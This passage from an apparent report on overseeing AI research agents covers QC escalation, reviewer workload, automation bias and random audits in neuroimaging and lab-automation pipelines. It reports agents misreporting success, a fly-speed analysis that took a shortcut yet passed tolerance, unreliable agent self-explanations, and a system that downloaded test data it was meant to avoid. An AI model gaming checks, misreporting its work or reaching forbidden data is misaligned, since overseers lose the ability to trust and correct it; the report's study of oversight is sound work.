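1. **Report.** The processing agent reports a good alignment, because the program ended normally and the file passed the validator.
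2. **Rejection.** The QC agent inspects slices through the scan and fails it, because the front of the brain lies outside the template's outline.
3. **Hold.** The gate keeps the image out of connectivity estimation, while other people's scans continue.
4. **Version check.** The supervisor compares fingerprints to confirm that both agents examined the same file. If the QC agent opened yesterday's image, there is no real disagreement.
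5. **Second method.** The supervisor orders an alignment with a different, previously approved program, starting from the same skull-stripped image.
6. **Second verdict.** The QC agent judges the new image by the same criteria. If the image passes, it replaces the old one and the pipeline continues. If it fails, the case goes to a person.

If the QC agent passes the image at the last step, the two programs' placements of the brain still need to be compared. If they differ by about 8 millimetres, the second program probably corrected the error. If they are almost the same, the QC agent has given opposite verdicts on nearly identical images, and a person should see the case despite the pass.

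If both alignments fail, the fault may well lie elsewhere. The reviewer should receive the original scan, the skull-stripped image, both alignments drawn over the template, and a list of the results that use the stripped image. If the original scan shows that skull stripping removed part of the frontal lobe, the reviewer would send the case back to that step and hold the grey-matter volume measurement, which uses the same damaged image. If the scan instead shows a healthy but unusually shaped brain that the QC agent wrongly rejected, the reviewer can approve one of the alignments and record why.

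The supervisor shouldn't keep trying new methods until one passes. If part of the brain is missing, every alignment is faulty, but a QC agent with 80% sensitivity still has a 20% chance of passing each one. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of three further attempts passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Allowing only one further attempt keeps that chance at 20%.

### How existing systems call in a person

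NeuroAgent's interface lets researchers approve decisions, such as how tasks are divided, and take over when automatic repair fails. The disputed alignment would never reach them, because NeuroAgent's validator doesn't check the brain's position.

Zhong and colleagues estimate that roughly one in four preprocessing cases needs a retry or a human, based on the share of scripts that failed their 33-case benchmark rather than on a log of real runs. The estimate also combines retries, which use computing time, with escalations, which use a person's time. NeuroAgent's registry records the status, duration and token use of each step, so they should have been able to count the escalations in the real runs. They report neither that number nor what the researchers decided in those cases.

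AutoLabs, which writes protocols for a liquid-handling robot, involves the user earlier. One of its agents asks the user about ambiguities in the request, such as whether a starting material is solid or liquid. After the automatic self-checks, the user chooses hardware options such as the size of the pipette tips. R&D World also lists human review before execution among the published safeguards.

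Panapitiya and colleagues measured how users' answers affected accuracy. Three data scientists and software engineers answered the agents' questions but were told not to correct mistakes unprompted. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting protocols were less accurate than those from automatic runs, in which the reply to every question was to use their best judgment and proceed. An expert in the robot, who could also correct mistakes, improved the results on most experiments.

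The trial was small, with three non-experts and one expert, but it supports sending questions to someone who knows the answer. The non-experts hadn't designed the experiments, and a vague reply from them may have replaced a reasonable guess by the model. Panapitiya and colleagues report these outcomes but not how often the agents asked a question or how often a reviewer stopped a protocol. The number of reviews could also become a problem. PNNL (2026), the US national laboratory behind AutoLabs, says automation lets researchers perform five to ten times as many experiments as they could by hand, and someone has to review the protocols for all of them.

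*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that orders chemical measurements and decides which reactions to examine next. Humans approve the limits of a campaign before it starts, and an emergency stop blocks all further measurements until a human releases it. But the researchers haven't tested a campaign in which an undesirable condition pauses the work until a human decides whether to resume, so there is no escalation rate to report.

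Luthra and colleagues come closest to measuring outcomes. They kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and had language models label who introduced, caught and fixed each error. Cases where the scientist caught another participant's error made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three sessions. The scientist took part throughout instead of waiting for cases to arrive, so these aren't escalation rates. The figures also leave out errors that nobody noticed. The labels are imperfect too, as a human annotator who checked samples of the reconstructed chains of events confirmed between 62% and 86% of them.

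### How many cases reach a person

Even a fairly accurate QC agent can create a lot of review work. Suppose a study of 200 people has four checkpoints per person, or 800 checks in total, and 3% of the artifacts are faulty. The QC agent catches 80% of the faulty artifacts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

- Of the 24 faulty artifacts, the agent flags 19 and passes 5.
- Of the 776 sound artifacts, it flags 39.
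- If every flagged artifact goes to a person, that person receives 58 cases, of which 19 are real.

Two out of three cases are therefore false alarms. At ten minutes each, the 58 cases take nearly ten hours.

A stricter or more lenient threshold changes both the workload and the number of missed faults. To estimate by how much, suppose that the QC agent gives every artifact a suspicion score, and that the scores of sound and faulty artifacts form two bell curves of the same width. Moving the threshold then gives these results:

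| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Cases for review | Real faults among them | Faults that pass unseen | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 21 | 14 | 10 | 4 hours |
| 5% | 80% | 58 | 19 | 5 | 10 hours |
| 10% | 89% | 99 | 21 | 3 | 16 hours |
| 20% | 95% | 178 | 23 | 1 | 30 hours |

Each additional fault takes more cases to find than the last. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% adds 41 cases to review and finds about two more faults. Raising it again to 20% adds another 79 and finds one or two more. A laboratory might accept the extra review for a diagnosis, but probably not for an exploratory average over many people.

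Letting the supervisor try a second method first, as in the disputed alignment, reduces the load much further. Suppose that the second method corrects half of the real faults and gives a sound result wherever the first one did, and that the QC agent's second verdict is independent of its first. Of the 39 false alarms, only 2 would fail again. Of the 19 real faults, about 10 would remain, and the QC agent would catch about 8 of those. The person would receive about 10 cases instead of 58, but the QC agent would miss about 2 more faults on the second verdict, raising the total missed from 5 to 7.

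That saving depends heavily on the QC agent's second check being independent of its first. If the agent flags a brain because of its unusual shape, it will probably flag it again after the second alignment. If all 39 false alarms recurred this way, the person would still receive nearly 50 cases.

The 800 checks aren't fully independent either, because poor skull-stripping in one scan can cause failures at several later checkpoints. Grouping each person's failures, earliest first, would turn them into a single case.

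### What oversight involves in a laboratory

Reviewing a case may take much longer than ten minutes if the reviewer has to reconstruct what an agent did. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe this work at a computational biology laboratory they observed, where staff test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish between auditing an agent's work after a run, monitoring it during the run, and steering the agent beforehand through instructions and permissions.

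Auditing an agent's steps can reveal faults that don't show in its result. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The lead researcher, who called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong", discovered the shortcut only when the team reviewed the agent's steps.

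However, auditing happens after the damage is done, and the records can be too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for the records because it may be incomplete or wrong.

Monitoring could catch an error earlier if the display makes the error visible. In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. These legs alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has already gone wrong.

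The same plot can look normal even when the labels are wrong. Python indexes from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the curves still alternate. Live monitoring adds time pressure because the reader has to understand the display while the agent keeps working. The laboratory's staff don't watch agents continuously, so the plot illustrates what a good display might contain but isn't evidence that live monitoring works.

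Steering prevents some errors, but someone has to anticipate them. The laboratory's staff debated how much of the method to include in their instructions. In a small experiment, an agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions than with detailed ones, but the detailed ones used more tokens. Detailed instructions also take the scientist time to write and can amount to giving the agent the solution, which in everyday use would remove much of the reason for delegating the task.

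The fieldwork is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often each practice catches a fault. It does show why a stop button offers little protection by itself, since the person has to know when to press it. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may stop a run, inspect the records, demand a rerun or contest a result, and to give those people time and training. Otherwise, the reviewer may take the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing. In the example with 800 checks, giving people time means putting the ten hours of review into someone's schedule.

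### How well people judge agents' work

A reviewer who sees an agent's verdict may follow it too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting contradictory information. It cites evidence from aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis with AI, and notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

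*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the automation failed to flag, from commission errors, in which they abandon a correct judgment because of a wrong automated cue. A scientist may make an omission error by never opening a flawed scan because the QC agent passed it, or a commission error by approving an alignment they can see is bad because the processing agent reported a high score. A supervisor agent can also make a commission error if it gives up a correct verdict after a specialist's confident reply.

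Telling reviewers that the verdict came from an AI may not help much. In an experiment that the same paper cites, clinicians received identical wrong advice labelled as from either an AI or a human expert, and the label did not affect their accuracy. A more promising precaution is to hide both agents' verdicts until the reviewer has recorded their own.

Reviewers also miss many faults even when they work without automated advice. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little.

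*DiscoveryAgent* ran a similar test by inserting errors into a paper written from an agent's work. The errors misrepresented the code or the logs, and eight people had one hour each to find them. Four had the paper and the code, while the other four also had the research records and an audit agent that could answer questions about them.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
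| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but four people per group are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. Some of the other reported problems may have been faults already in the paper rather than false alarms. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of the records from that of the audit agent. For a laboratory, the result for paper and code is more worrying, because four people with access to the code spent an hour each and found only one inserted error between them.

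The reviewers questioned what the audit agent told them. One challenged a supposed numerical error by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim. A reviewer who had copied the agent's first answer would have reported an error that didn't exist.

Experts catch some kinds of faults more reliably than others. The AutoLabs expert corrected conceptual mistakes and calculations but overlooked missing stirring commands, as well as caps and stirring speeds assigned to the wrong plates. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to miss when an expert concentrates on the chemicals. Ordinary code could check many of them, leaving the expert more time for what code can't check.

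In the X-ray experiments, the scientist often noticed problems by looking at the plots. The lead agent confirmed that a setting allowing measurements as close as 0.01 millimetres apart was in place, but the scientist saw on the map that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. Another agent then found and corrected the faulty code. The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. Agents therefore need a way to question a human's decision before they act on it.

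Experts cannot settle some disputes by looking for mistakes. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) examines agents that analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics made 120 judgments of 40 such analyses, without knowing that agents had produced them. They judged analyses on both sides of each question to be free of major methodological errors.

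If two agents disagree over which of two defensible methods to use, sending the case to an expert may just replace the agents' preferences with the expert's. A plan that the team fixed before seeing the results can settle the disagreement. Without such a plan, reporting both analyses would be more honest than letting the expert pick the more attractive one.

### Auditing artifacts that passed

Escalation starts only when someone or something detects a problem. In the example with 800 checks, 5 of the 24 faults never reach the supervisor or a person, however well they judge cases. The fruit-fly analysis would not have reached them either, because its answer was within tolerance and nothing contradicted it.

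Random audits address this gap by having a person examine a random sample of the artifacts that passed. In the example, the QC agent passes 742 artifacts, of which 5 are faulty. A random sample of 60 has only about a one-in-three chance of containing any of the 5, so audits are an inefficient way to find rare, isolated faults. Examining those 60 at ten minutes each would also take another ten hours.

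Random samples of passed artifacts are much better at revealing a fault that the QC agent misses systematically than one it misses occasionally. Suppose the agent doesn't recognise a problem with one hospital's scanner, and 10% of the passed artifacts are faulty as a result. A random sample of 60 would include at least one faulty artifact more than 99% of the time, and a sample of 20 would do so 88% of the time.

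The earlier limit of 5% for a clean sample of 60 holds only if auditors never miss a fault. If they miss half of the faults, the limit rises to about 10%. A laboratory can estimate what share of faults its auditors miss by adding a few artifacts with planted faults to the sample.

Mixing the audit sample with the escalated cases, without labeling them, would also reduce automation bias, because the reviewer couldn't assume that every case was flawed or that an artifact was sound because it had passed. The reviewer should examine the method as well as the output, because the fruit-fly answer would also have passed a second check of its numbers.

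When an audit finds a fault, researchers can use the provenance record to find other artifacts that share its cause. An audit agent helped the *DiscoveryAgent* team do this after their system downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The agent traced the download to a particular round, and the team then restored the state saved at the end of round 5, blocked the route to the data and repeated the work from round 6 onwards.
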